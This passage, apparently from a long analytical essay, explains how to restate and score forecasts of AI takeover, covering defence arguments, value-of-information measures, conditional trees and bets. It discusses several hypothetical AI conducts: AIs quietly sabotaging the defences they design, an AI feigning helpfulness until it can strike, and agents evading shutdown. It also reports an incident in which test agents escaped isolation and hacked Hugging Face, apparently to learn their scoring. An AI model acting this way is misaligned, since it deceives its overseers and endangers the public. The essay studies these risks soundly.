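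For the biological attack, he estimates that better air could cut the transmission of a disease fourfold, immediate warnings to infected people threefold, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these give an 18-fold reduction. He gives a range of 10 to 20 and says this would stop even measles from spreading, but that is true only near the top of the range. A measles patient typically infects 12 to 18 people where nobody is immune, so after a tenfold reduction each patient would still infect more than one other person on average. The outbreak would still grow, but far more slowly, which would give the defenders more time.

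Detection matters even more for a disease that spreads without symptoms. Buterin proposes continuous genetic sequencing of the environment to find viruses that nobody has seen before. If it worked, defenders could start responding while the virus was still spreading, instead of when people began to die. He concedes that his countermeasures don't cover tiny killer drones or "mirror life", meaning organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural ones. But he thinks neither could kill everyone suddenly, and a slower attack gives people more chance to respond.

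Buterin doesn't claim that people would win cleanly. He says an all-out biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous, and that his defences depend on three conditions:

- Local authorities, whether human or AI, control physical security, and they aren't all puppets of the attacker.
- The attacker can't hack everyone's defences at once.
- The attacker doesn't control information so completely that nobody wants to build defences.

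He defends the second by arguing that programmers with very capable AI can find the flaws in their software before they release it. He admits that he is more optimistic about this than most leading cybersecurity experts. For the third, he wants people to have their own AI systems that warn them when another AI is manipulating them.

Even if his optimism is wrong, a forecaster could use each of his three conditions as part of a forecast. Someone who expects a single company to supply security systems to every government should give AI a better chance of winning than someone who expects each country to build its own.

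### Who would build the defences

Buterin's argument requires the second-strongest AI to be on humanity's side, and the best replies concern this requirement. In the discussion below his *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo points out that in this ending nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. Abram Demski, an AI researcher, adds that AI systems would design all the new defences, and that the best of these systems belong to one hostile coalition. If a defence threatened the coalition's plans, the AIs could fail to invent it or produce a poor version.

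Tom Davidson, another participant, thought such sabotage might be hard to hide. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for their own list. If the experts found an excellent idea that the AI had missed, the company would have reason to suspect the AI. Kokotajlo doubted that this would settle anything, because he expected the AI to fund plenty of impressive defensive projects but leave out the ones that would work, and people to disagree about whether the omissions meant anything.

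Both could be right at different levels of AI ability. Davidson's test works while human experts can still recognize a good idea that the AI withheld, but it becomes less useful as the AI's designs become too advanced for them to judge. A forecaster can account for this by stating in the condition whether people independent of the AI have tested the defences.

Kokotajlo and Davidson also disagree about how long a head start must be to matter. Kokotajlo thinks that if friendly AI systems are six months behind a hostile one, they will probably lose, though he would be more hopeful if several companies were within three months of the leader. Davidson answers that building physical infrastructure and taking over the world would take years, so six months is tolerable.

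In the two-clock model, they seem to disagree mainly about how long the attack would take. If the attack takes 24 months on average and the defenders need 12 months once they start, a six-month delay in starting raises the attacker's chance of winning from 33% to 48%. If the attack takes two months on average, the attacker has a 95% chance of finishing before the defenders start. Davidson's answer is reasonable if an AI needs factories and armies to win, but it fails if a few laboratories are enough.

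Yudkowsky, who said he hadn't yet read Buterin's essay, questioned whether people would build defences in time. Chatbots had already drawn some users into delusions, and he asked why nobody had built an AI beforehand that could talk them out of it. He also noted that governments didn't shut down research that makes viruses more dangerous even after COVID-19. His examples show that people may fail to build a defence even when they could, and Buterin agrees that many of his own proposals would be unrealistic on a short timeline. This is a reason to specify in a forecast which defences people have installed, and to count only those.

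Kokotajlo also conceded that longer timelines leave more room for defence, and he suspected that real events would be messier than his scenario, perhaps more like a war than a single clean strike. He still thought the situation would be grim once a hostile superintelligence had the trust of its developer and the US government.

### An attacker that waits

That last point leads to the hardest objection, which is that a superior AI doesn't have to attack a prepared opponent. It can be helpful for years, let people grow dependent on it, and attack only when their defences no longer matter. Consensus-1 does roughly this, since it kills people only after it controls the world, and by then all three of Buterin's conditions have failed.

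Buterin argues that even a good chance of partial failure would deter an AI that already holds a powerful position. He is probably right that it would hesitate, but it would then be waiting, and deterrence works only while the defences stay strong enough. A long peace would therefore be weak evidence that the danger had passed.

The AI also takes a risk by waiting. If people have a 20% chance each year of discovering its aims or replacing it with a different system, it has only a 33% chance of lasting five years. It would then do better to attack today if its chance of success today were above 33%, even if an attack in five years were certain to succeed. If the yearly chance is only 1%, the AI has a 95% chance of lasting five years, and the risk of waiting is small.

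The AI gains from waiting only if its chance of winning grows fast enough to make up for what it loses in the meantime. Defences may also improve while it waits, and this is more likely if people build and check them without relying on the AI. The claim that the AI will simply wait therefore depends on assumptions about how well it can hide, how long developers will keep it, and who will control the defences during that time. Anyone who makes this claim should be willing to put numbers on those assumptions.

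For an attacker that can wait, the forecaster also has to decide when the clocks start. If they start with the first open attack, the forecast will make the defenders look hopeless, because the AI will have chosen a moment when it will almost certainly win. If they start when people first deploy an AI with hostile aims, the forecast also covers the years of waiting, when the defenders might catch it. People may not learn that date until much later, so a public forecast would have to start from an observable event, such as the release of the first system that passes a stated test.

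### Two forecasts for two levels of defence

A forecaster could add a condition like this to the capability and deployment she has already stated:

> On the day the AI system passes the test, the United States, China and the European Union each have the legal power to order a cloud company to shut down an AI system. In the previous 12 months, each has held an unannounced drill in which officials found a simulated runaway system within 72 hours and shut down every copy within another 24. Independent inspectors have published the results.

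She would then give one probability of AI takeover if the condition holds, say 4%, and another if it doesn't, say 12%. If she thinks there is a 25% chance that governments will be this well prepared, her overall forecast is 0.25 × 4% + 0.75 × 12%, or 10%. Someone who expects the AI to wait until drills of this kind no longer matter might say 11% and 12%, and readers could see from the smaller gap that the two disagree about how much preparation helps.

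Forecasts about government action can help in judging the 25%. In its 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when the United States, Britain or the EU would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. On June 12, shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models under export-control rules. It is debatable whether this counts as restricting an initial public release on safety grounds, but it shows that a government can act quickly. Restricting a release is still much easier than finding and shutting down a system that is trying to hide.

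Drills can also measure how long each side takes. Evaluators could run the same simulated attack many times on an undefended network, then repeat it with a security team on duty. If the AI needs 24 hours on average when nobody resists, and wins a third of the defended runs, the formula puts the defenders' average time at 12 hours. Runs in which the team doesn't know that an attack is coming would show how much of that time goes to noticing it. Testing only on an undefended network would measure only *a*, and a forecaster who relied on that test would be assuming the case in the top row of the first table, where the AI always wins eventually.

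## Choosing early questions that bear on the final claim

A forecaster who has stated the outcome, the deadline and all the conditions may still have to wait until 2050 or 2100 to find out whether she was right, and if AI wins, there may be no one left to check. To learn anything sooner, she needs *early questions*, which resolve within a few years and whose answers should change her probability that AI would win. Most questions about AI that resolve soon have little bearing on that. The Forecasting Research Institute has developed a way to measure how much a question bears on the final outcome before anyone knows the answer.

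### What an answer is worth

The *value of information* of an early question is how much a forecaster expects the answer to change her probability for the final outcome. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the full report by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues on the institute's adversarial collaboration, gives an example. A concerned participant puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25% and gives an early question a 20% chance of "yes". A yes would lower her estimate to 6.2%, and a no would raise it to 29.7%. A yes would be good news in this way if, for instance, the question were whether researchers will have solved a major safety problem.

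| Answer | Chance | Risk afterwards | Chance × risk | Change in risk | Chance × size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 20% | 6.2% | 1.24% | −18.8 points | 3.76 points |
| No | 80% | 29.7% | 23.76% | +4.7 points | 3.76 points |
| Total | 100% | | 25.00% | | 7.52 points |

The fourth column has to add up to her present estimate. If it came to 22%, she would already expect to end up at 22% on average, so her estimate today should be 22%. For the same reason, the possible rise and the possible fall cancel out when weighted by their chances. She still expects her estimate to move by 7.5 points on average, up or down.

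The institute uses a logarithmic version of this average, because it considers a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. A forecaster's *log score* is the logarithm of the probability she gave to what actually happened. The value of information is the improvement she expects in that score from learning the answer:

value of information = P(yes) × *D*(risk after yes, risk now) + P(no) × *D*(risk after no, risk now),

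where *D*(*p*, *q*) = *p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

With base-10 logarithms, *D* is 0.0536 for a yes and 0.0025 for a no, so the value is 0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025, or 0.0127. The maximum possible value is 0.244, which she would get from learning with certainty whether the catastrophe would happen. The early question therefore provides about 5% of the maximum. The example represents the typical concerned participant's single best question.

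The matching example for a skeptic starts at 1%. There is a 20% chance of a yes, which would raise the estimate to 3.37%, and an 80% chance of a no, which would lower it to 0.41%. The average change is less than one percentage point, but the question is still expected to remove almost 10% of the uncertainty that an oracle would, because someone at 1% starts with much less uncertainty.

As with the virology test, a forecaster's current estimate limits how likely she can think a large rise is. If her estimate is 0.1%, she can't give more than a 10% chance to a result that would raise it to 1%. This helps explain why the most frightening events often make poor early questions. The skeptics' median estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI caused two large disasters by 2030, the second worse than the first. But they gave this only about a 0.2% chance, so they expected to learn very little from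 asking.

### Narrowing a disagreement

The institute's companion measure, the *value of discrimination*, is how much an answer should reduce the disagreement between two people. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with two participants they call Blake and Yael, and an early question about whether evaluators would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down.

| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
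|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe today | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance of "yes" | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk after a yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk after a no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

To average the last two gaps, the institute needs a single chance of yes. It combines the two participants' odds into a chance of 22.2%, so the expected gap is 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or 21.7 points. That is one point less than today, which is where the collaboration's 5% result comes from. (Rosenberg and colleagues print 21.48 points. They seem to have taken the 5.35% reduction on their logarithmic scale and applied it to the gap in points.)

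A yes would drive Blake and Yael further apart, since both would become more worried but Yael far more so, and any expected narrowing therefore comes from a no. How much narrowing to expect depends on whose chance of yes we use. With Yael's 31.5%, the expected gap is 22.7 points, the same as now, while with Blake's 15% it is 20.9. Neither can expect their own estimate to move in a particular direction, but Blake can expect Yael's to come down, because he thinks a no is more likely than she does. If two people agree on the chance of yes, they can't expect the answer to bring them closer, however much it matters to either of them, so a good shared question is one where they disagree about that chance.

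### Asking experts what would change their minds

The participants and the institute's staff came up with about 250 ideas for early questions, and even the best did little to close the gap. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a separate project that tried to find better ones through structured interviews with three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk.

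Each interviewee first gave a probability that AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100. The interviewers then asked for events that would substantially change that probability and were at least 10% likely, either unconditionally or given an earlier event. Interviewees picked two to five events and estimated how much each would raise or lower the risk.

A *conditional tree* is a diagram of these answers. Each event is a branching point, and each branch is labeled with the factor by which the risk changes. McCaslin and colleagues explain it with a made-up disease. Learning that a person is vaccinated halves the chance that they are infected, and then learning that they have been exposed multiplies it by 3.5. An initial 10% chance falls to 5%, then rises to 17.5%. Interviewees learned the basics in about ten minutes.

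The team turned the events into 75 questions with rules for resolving them. One resolves yes if AI systems do any of several things to a country's people by 2030, such as keeping at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their estimate of the final risk. McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of the questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. The table shows the top five from each source, with their average value as a share of an oracle's.

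| Question from the interviews | Value | Question from the platforms | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | 6.3% | Researchers succeed at "superalignment" | 0.28% |
| AI takes away rights or property through administrative systems | 3.6% | A machine passes the Turing test set in a well-known bet | 0.27% |
| Revenue from deep learning | 1.7% | Brain emulation | 0.23% |
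| Developers have to shut down a power-seeking AI | 1.6% | Machines match human intelligence | 0.14% |
| Pathogens that could cause extinction become feasible | 1.4% | Restrictions on computing power | 0.13% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than every platform question. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions, a difference unlikely to arise by chance. Among questions that resolve between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference could be due to chance.

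The platforms were easy to beat because their users choose questions that interest them and mostly aren't trying to predict extinction. The ratings came from only eight people, all fairly skeptical about the risk, and some were made in under a minute. They also record how forecasters expect to revise their views, and nobody can check before 2030 whether the forecasters will revise them that way.

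The top question, about large-scale deaths from AI, has a more basic weakness. Such deaths would be strong evidence about the final risk because they would already be partway to the final outcome. The more closely an event resembles that outcome, the more informative it tends to be and the less time it leaves to act. Revenue from deep learning scored only about a quarter as well, but people can observe it every year without anyone being hurt.

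The public can now answer some of these questions too. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) series contains the final question, four of the most informative earlier questions, and four question pairs. In each pair, forecasters estimate the final risk under each outcome of one earlier question. The series closes in July 2100.

### The replication question in 2026

The question that Blake and Yael answered was the adversarial collaboration's strongest shared question, and events have since begun to bear on it. It has a deadline of December 31, 2030. To resolve as yes, "the ARC Evals project, or a project with similar objectives" must conclude that state-of-the-art AI models can do three things (ARC Evals is METR's former name):

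1. "devise effective strategies for autonomous replication", meaning detailed plans for copying themselves without direct human intervention;
2. "effectively acquire resources", physical or digital, that they need to run and to replicate;
3. "successfully evade being deactivated when operating 'in the wild'", meaning outside a controlled environment.

The evidence has to come from the real world or from tests that closely simulate it. What counts as effective depends on the evaluators' own standards. If several evaluators disagree, a panel of experts works out what most of the evaluators believe.

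In 2023, the concerned group's median chance of yes was 25% and the skeptics' was 1%. These numbers are rough, since the concerned group's median was 40% on an almost identical question that participants answered in about ten minutes instead of an hour.

In the most relevant event so far, in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The attack lasted from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, and OpenAI concluded on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and METR thought they did so mainly to find out how the test was scored.

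This comes closest to the second ability. The agents got into someone else's computers, which is one way to acquire resources. But they seem to have wanted information about the test, while the criteria concern resources for running and replicating.

The evidence on replication is weaker. Hundreds of agents cooperated, but OpenAI had started them itself, and cooperating with existing copies is different from making new ones. As for avoiding shutdown, OpenAI didn't trace the attack to its own agents until a week after it ended. That delay shows how slowly a developer can notice a problem, but not that the agents could have resisted an attempt to stop them. AISI's security team stopped its own agents within an hour of noticing them.

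METR's findings about the attack therefore don't amount to the conclusion the question requires, so the question remains open. But a yes should look more likely than it did in 2023, and with four years left, a forecaster would need a good reason to stay at 1%.

The participants' answers also indicate what such a change should do to their final estimates. The median skeptic gave a 1% risk of catastrophe after a yes and 0.1% after a no. Someone with those numbers who now thinks a yes is 50% likely should put the risk at 0.55%, about five times the original figure. The concerned group's medians were 25% after a yes and about 23% after a no, so a concerned participant would hardly move. Blake and Yael would grow further apart. If both raised their chance of yes to 60%, her estimate would go from 22.9% to 26.1%, and his from 0.20% to 0.21%. (All of this assumes that the attack matters to the final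 risk only through this one question.)

### When people deny that the question matters

Blake barely reacts to either answer, and he isn't unusual. Another skeptic, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call James, explained why a yes wouldn't worry him much. The models might only barely have the three abilities. They might never use them outside a test, or might use them without harming anyone. A yes would also probably lead people to work harder on safety.

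Concerned participants disagreed among themselves. Xander would have raised his estimate by ten points, because a yes would mean dangerous AI was closer. Zoe would have been slightly less worried, because a yes would reassure her that evaluators were good enough to discover such abilities by 2030. Riley saw both effects and couldn't tell which was larger.

Other questions divided people even more. The institute asked everyone how their estimate would change if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. Ten participants would have become more worried and eight less worried, while four wouldn't have changed their estimates. If researchers solved the alignment problem to the satisfaction of most people who had thought carefully about it, the concerned group's median risk would have dropped from 25% to 2%, while the skeptics' wouldn't have changed. Of the questions that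 resolved by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people who already agreed with them would change their minds.

Some of this is reasonable, since a person who thinks a dangerous AI would hide its abilities until it could win would learn little from a test that finds nothing. But people may also be picturing different events. Someone who expects AI to be dangerous may imagine the question resolving yes because a model holds out against a government that is trying to switch it off, while someone who doesn't may imagine it resolving yes only on a technicality. They might revise their estimates by the same amount if they saw the same event.

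People can easily fit an event to either view after it happens. A concerned reader can say of the Hugging Face attack that supposedly isolated agents organized themselves and broke into a real company. A skeptic can answer that agents in a hacking test did some hacking, apparently to raise their score, and that OpenAI then moved to contain them. Both descriptions are accurate, so neither reader has to change their estimate unless they wrote down beforehand what such an event would mean to them.

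### Writing the revisions down first

Adversarial collaborations are meant to prevent this by having both sides agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. For an early question, each person should record the exact wording, the probability they assign to yes, and their estimate of the final risk if the answer is yes and if it is no.

Writing down the estimates that would follow a yes and a no exposes a common inconsistency, because their average, weighted by the chance of each answer, has to equal the present estimate. If a concerned forecaster is at 20%, gives the replication question a 30% chance of yes, and says a yes would raise her to 40%, then a no must lower her to 11.4%. She can't raise her estimate after a yes and leave it unchanged after a no. The same constraint applies to a skeptic. If he is at 1%, gives a yes only a 5% chance, and would halve his estimate after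 a no, then a yes must raise him to 10.5%.

A person may still write that neither answer would change anything. This is useful too, because someone who has called a question irrelevant can't cite the result later as support. If both sides write this about a question, they should replace it.

Forecasters can deal with imagining different events by dividing the answer into grades. The table shows how two people might do this for the replication question. The numbers are invented, but each person's add up correctly, to 20% for the concerned forecaster and 0.12% for the skeptic.

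| What evaluators find by the end of 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk afterwards | Skeptic: chance | Skeptic: risk afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three abilities | 10% | 10% | 50% | 0.08% |
| One or two of them | 35% | 16% | 40% | 0.1% |
| All three, but only in tests | 40% | 20% | 9% | 0.2% |
| All three, and a copy has run outside its developer's control for a month | 15% | 36% | 1% | 2.2% |

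The table now has a row for James's objection that a yes might be trivial, and he can give it as little weight as he likes. But he also has to say what he would think if the event weren't trivial.

One question will rarely settle much, so the two sides will want several. They can't just add up the questions' values, because the answers may be related. If AI can copy itself and evade shutdown, it can probably also write and release new AI software without permission, so someone who already knows the first answer learns less from the second. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask participants how they would react to combinations of events. For the most important pairs of questions, forecasters could write down the risk they would assign under each of the four possible combinations of answers.

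Someone who doubts the other side's questions can still use them. The EA Forum post *conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests taking the structure of another person's model and filling in one's own probabilities. A skeptic who did this with a concerned forecaster's tree might find that he rejects one particular step. That step would then be a better subject for the next early question than the whole argument.

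The two sides should also decide beforehand how they will measure whether they have come closer. In the bottom row of the table, the gap between their estimates would grow from about 20 percentage points to 34, but the concerned forecaster's estimate would fall from about 170 times the skeptic's to 16 times.

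## Scoring and revising a restated claim

In this invented example, forecaster A is very worried about AI and forecaster B isn't. They want to replace "a superhuman AI would eventually win" with a claim that both can assign probabilities to and that someone can later score. Their sheet and probabilities are also invented.

### One claim on one sheet

| Part of the claim | What A and B agree on |
|---|---|
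| Capability | AI agents win at least 45 of 50 matches of network attack and defence against teams of five professional security engineers, who may use any AI system that has been on sale for a year. An independent body publishes the results. |
| Deployment | At least three companies run systems this strong, with at least 1 million copies in total on the open internet, by the companies' published figures. |
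| Day one | The first day on which the capability and deployment conditions both hold. If it hasn't come by the end of 2035, the forecasts are void. |
| Outcome | AI systems control the armed forces of countries with more than half of the world's population for 12 months in a row, against the published orders of those countries' governments. Extinction caused by AI also counts. |
| Deadline | Ten years after day one |
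| Prepared defenders | On day one, the United States, China and the EU can each legally order a cloud company to shut down an AI system. In the previous year, each has found a simulated runaway system within 72 hours in an unannounced drill and shut it down within another 24. |
| Unprepared defenders | Anything less |
| Copying question | By the end of 2028, will an independent evaluator report that an AI agent has copied itself to computers outside its developer's control and kept running there for 30 days? |
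| Defended-network question | By the end of 2029, if an independent body runs a simulated attack 30 times against a security team on duty, will AI agents succeed before the team stops them in at least 10 runs? |

A puts the chance of an AI win at 60% if the defenders are unprepared and 20% if they are prepared. B says 10% and 2%.

A accepts a network contest as the test of "superhuman" because she thinks an AI that dominated computer networks could get most other kinds of power. Anything short of "prepared" counts as "unprepared", so exactly one of each person's two forecasts will get a score once day one comes.

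### What the final result would show

Suppose day one comes in 2033, the defenders are prepared, and AI hasn't won by 2043. A's Brier score is 0.2², or 0.04, and B's is 0.02², or 0.0004. Their forecasts for unprepared defenders are void.

B's score is a hundred times better, but the result is only weak evidence for B over A, because A also expected AI to lose, with a probability of 80%. An observer who at first trusts the two equally can picture 100 possible worlds, 50 that work as A thinks and 50 as B thinks. AI fails to win against prepared defenders in 40 of A's worlds and 49 of B's. Of the 89 worlds that match the result, 40 are A's, so her trust in A falls only from 50% to 45%.

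| What happens | A's score | B's score | Observer's trust in A afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders are prepared, AI doesn't win | 0.04 | 0.0004 | 45% |
| Defenders are prepared, AI wins | 0.64 | 0.96 | 91% |
| Defenders are unprepared, AI doesn't win | 0.36 | 0.01 | 31% |
| Defenders are unprepared, AI wins | 0.16 | 0.81 | 86% |
| Day one doesn't come by the end of 2035 | Void | Void | 50% |

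A failure to win counts more against A when the defenders are unprepared, because A predicted that AI would win in that case. Even then, one loss leaves the observer's trust in A at 31%, which is far from a refutation. AI would have to lose about four separate contests against unprepared defenders, or 15 against prepared ones, to bring that trust below 5%, and we will observe only one history. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* estimates that it takes around 100 different questions to tell accurate forecasters from lucky ones.

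### Forecasts that never get a score

A and B may not even get that one result. Suppose both think there is a 40% chance that day one comes by the end of 2035, and a 25% chance that governments are prepared if it does. Their forecasts for prepared defenders then have a 10% chance of being scored, and their forecasts for unprepared defenders have a 30% chance. There is a 60% chance that day one doesn't come by then, in which case all their forecasts are void.

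A void forecast is evidence for neither side. If AI loses to prepared defenders, A may say it would have beaten unprepared ones, and B may say it would have lost to them too, but neither can point to a result. People also have little reason to be careful with a forecast they expect to be void. B could forecast 0% under a condition he thought would never hold, and his score would almost certainly not suffer.

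Money doesn't fully solve this. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, an article from the newsletter of the prediction site Manifold, considers a trader who thinks an event priced at 50% is 80% likely, in a market with an even chance of being void. If her money is tied up for five years, she can expect a gain of 30%, while a savings account paying 4% a year would safely earn her 22%. Few people would do much research for the extra 8 percentage points, and even fewer would do it for a forecast with a 90% chance of being void.

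A and B can reduce the problem by writing several versions of the sheet with easier conditions, such as 100,000 copies or 30 wins out of 50. They can also rely more on unconditional questions.

### What the early questions add

A gives the copying question a 70% chance of resolving yes, and B gives it 20%. Both write down beforehand how each answer would change their forecast for unprepared defenders. The observer combines the two forecasts, weighting each by how much she trusts the person who made it.

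| Answer to the copying question | A's score | B's score | A's forecast | B's forecast | Observer's trust in A | Observer's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet known | – | – | 60% | 10% | 50% | 35% |
| Yes | 0.09 | 0.64 | 66% | 18% | 78% | 55% |
| No | 0.49 | 0.04 | 46% | 8% | 27% | 18% |

So by the start of 2029, the observer's forecast of an AI win against unprepared defenders has moved from 35% to either 55% or 18%. Part of the change comes from A and B revising their own views, and part comes from her trusting one of them more. (Each person's revised forecasts average out to the present one only if a yes doesn't also change the chance that governments prepare. If a yes would frighten them into preparing, A and B need to use the chance of a yes in futures where the defenders stay unprepared.)

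The defended-network question is about the race between attack and defence. If A puts the chance of a yes at 80% and B at 40%, two yeses would raise the observer's trust in A to 88%, and two noes would lower it to 11%. One yes and one no would leave it close to where it began. These figures assume that the answers are unrelated.

If an observer trusts both people equally, a score will change her trust by half the gap between their forecasts, on average. The copying question has a gap of 50 points, so the average change is 25 points. The final forecasts for unprepared defenders have the same gap but only a 30% chance of being scored, which reduces the average change to 7.5 points. For prepared defenders, the gap is 18 points and the chance is 10%, which adds 0.9 points. The total for the final forecasts is 8.4 points, and that change may not come until the 2040s. Half of it comes from futures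 in which AI has won and few people will care about the scores.

The early questions therefore provide most of the test. But the observer is assuming that someone who is right about AI copying itself is also more likely to be right about AI taking over, and she needs evidence for that assumption.

### When preparation and danger rise together

A's forecasts of 60% without preparation and 20% with it don't imply that preparation would cut the risk by two-thirds, because governments may prepare for reasons that also affect the risk.

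In a hypothetical set of 200 equally likely futures after day one, AI systems have already caused alarming incidents in 100 and none in the other 100. Preparation halves the risk in both groups, from 40% to 20% with incidents and from 10% to 5% without them. But governments are far more likely to prepare after alarming incidents.

| | Futures with prepared defenders | AI wins | Futures with unprepared defenders | AI wins |
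|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming incidents | 80 | 16 | 20 | 8 |
| No such incidents | 20 | 1 | 80 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 17 | 100 | 16 |

The correct conditional forecasts are 17% with preparation and 16% without it. A minister who compared the two would conclude that preparing was useless or slightly harmful, although it halves the danger. Such a comparison can also overstate the benefit of preparing, because if careful governments both prepare and restrain their AI companies, the effect of the restraint will be attributed to the preparation.

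Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) note in *Reciprocal Scoring* that a forecaster who is sure masks save lives might still expect more COVID-19 deaths in a year with a mask mandate than in a year without one, because governments impose mandates when a pandemic is bad.

The economist Robin Hanson proposed "futarchy", in which traders bet on the outcome of each possible decision and the government chooses the option with the best price. Traders get their money back on bets about the options it rejects. The blogger Dynomight objects in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that these prices reflect how likely an outcome is if we *observe* a decision, but a decision-maker needs to know what happens if she *makes* it.

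Dynomight's example has two coins. Everyone knows that coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads. Traders buy contracts that pay $1 for heads, and only the coin with the higher price gets tossed. Coin A is the better bet for a single toss, but traders should pay more for coin B. If someone discovers before the market closes that coin B always lands tails, its price will collapse, it won't be tossed, and traders will get their money back. If it always lands heads, they will win. A Manifold user tried this, and the price of coin B rose to about 90%.

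Changing the payouts can't fix the problem in general. Two traders might agree about what will happen if their bet goes ahead and disagree only about what would have happened in the cases where it is void. No payout depends on what would have happened in those cases, so both traders would pay the same price even though they disagree about the decision's effect.

Hanson replies in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that the bias appears only when new information comes out after traders set the price and the decision is then made using that information. Decision-makers can avoid this by letting people with inside knowledge trade and by deciding at an announced time. They can also leave some decisions to chance. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes that a market would otherwise have approved. A reader pointed out that the bets would then have to be conditional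 on the choice having been random. *Securities Based Decision Markets (2021)* describes a similar result, that markets can reward honest forecasts if every option has some chance of being chosen.

Hanson's answer works for a company board that decides on a fixed day, but it is little help to A and B. Governments would spend years preparing for a runaway AI while new information kept arriving, which is the order of events he warns about. No government will decide by lottery whether to prepare at all. One could randomly choose which agencies get extra drills, but that would measure the effect on response times, not on the chance that AI wins.

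None of this invalidates the scoring. A and B can still accurately forecast what will happen in futures where governments prepare, but they can't treat the difference between the forecasts with and without preparation as the benefit of preparing.

### Paying the pessimist first

Someone who correctly predicts extinction can't collect a prize afterward. In 2017, Yudkowsky and the economist Bryan Caplan got around this by having Caplan pay first. He gave Yudkowsky $100 at once, which Yudkowsky could spend before any extinction. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI with hostile or indifferent aims hasn't ended the world by January 1, 2030 (Caplan 2017).

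The bet is a poor measure of what either man believes. Caplan called it mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, the rate at which $100 doubles in 13 years. The chance of doom at which Yudkowsky's side breaks even depends on what return he could earn elsewhere. It is 35% for someone who could earn 2% a year above inflation and 50% for someone who could earn nothing. Yudkowsky also warned readers not to treat the bet as a strong statement of his views. He had just lost two bets of several thousand dollars while Caplan kept winning his, and he joked that he hoped to use Caplan's luck to save the world.

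Others have since taken the pessimist's side on similar terms. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us all by the end of 2027*, the optimist puts the yearly risk of extinction at about one in ten million. Colbourn expected AGI within five years and gave it about a 90% chance of bringing doom. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) describes paying Colbourn $250 in return for an inflation-adjusted $500 in 2030. With less than four years to run, and again assuming a 2% return, Colbourn breaks even if the chance of doom is about 46%. This bet is therefore better evidence of real pessimism than the 2017 bet.

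A and B could make a bet of this kind on day one. If the defenders were unprepared, B would pay A $50, and A would promise to pay B $100, adjusted for inflation, ten years later if AI hadn't won. A would expect to repay $40 on average, and B would expect to receive $90. At 2% a year, the $50 would have grown to $61, so both would think the bet a good deal. The main danger is that A will default, because a pessimist who doesn't expect to survive may spend the money and be unable to repay it.

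One of Caplan's readers described an even earlier bet that came closer to the original claim. He said he had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 and would receive $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if somebody created a superintelligence with the wrong aims and the world survived. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky gains on average only if the chance of that outcome is below 1%. But the bet, as the reader described it, doesn't set how long the world must survive, so even ten years after someone built the superintelligence, Yudkowsky could say it was too early to pay.

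### Changing the conditions afterwards

Yudkowsky drafted careful terms for a $100 bet with Caplan. Caplan wins if there are still biological humans "running around on the surface of the Earth", or if a person deliberately uses an AI under their control to end the world. If the inflation index becomes unreliable, the two will agree on another. The possibility that we live in a simulation doesn't count.

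A and B need the same care, since each will have a tempting excuse. If AI fails against prepared defenders, A could say the drills were only for show, or that an AI which wins network matches isn't truly superhuman. If AI systems seize the armies, B could say the systems were secretly following a general's orders. Either might be right, so they should settle such points before they know whom the answer will help.

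They should publish the sheet with its date and name someone to judge it. If A later decides that drills are a bad test of preparation, she can write a new sheet with a better test, but she should still accept the score on the old one. They also need a rule for accidents that are no one's fault. For instance, if the body that runs the contest closes, the judge could name a replacement or declare the forecasts void.

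Some bets and forecasts let a named person's opinion decide the outcome. In Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, by the end of 2044, Caplan finds it plausible that one of several dramatic changes in the world economy has happened, so Karnofsky has to trust his opponent. A forecasting question due to resolve in 2030 asks whether Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists. This avoids an argument about how to define AGI, but forecasters then have to predict Bostrom's opinion as well as the state of AI.

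### Predicting another group's forecast

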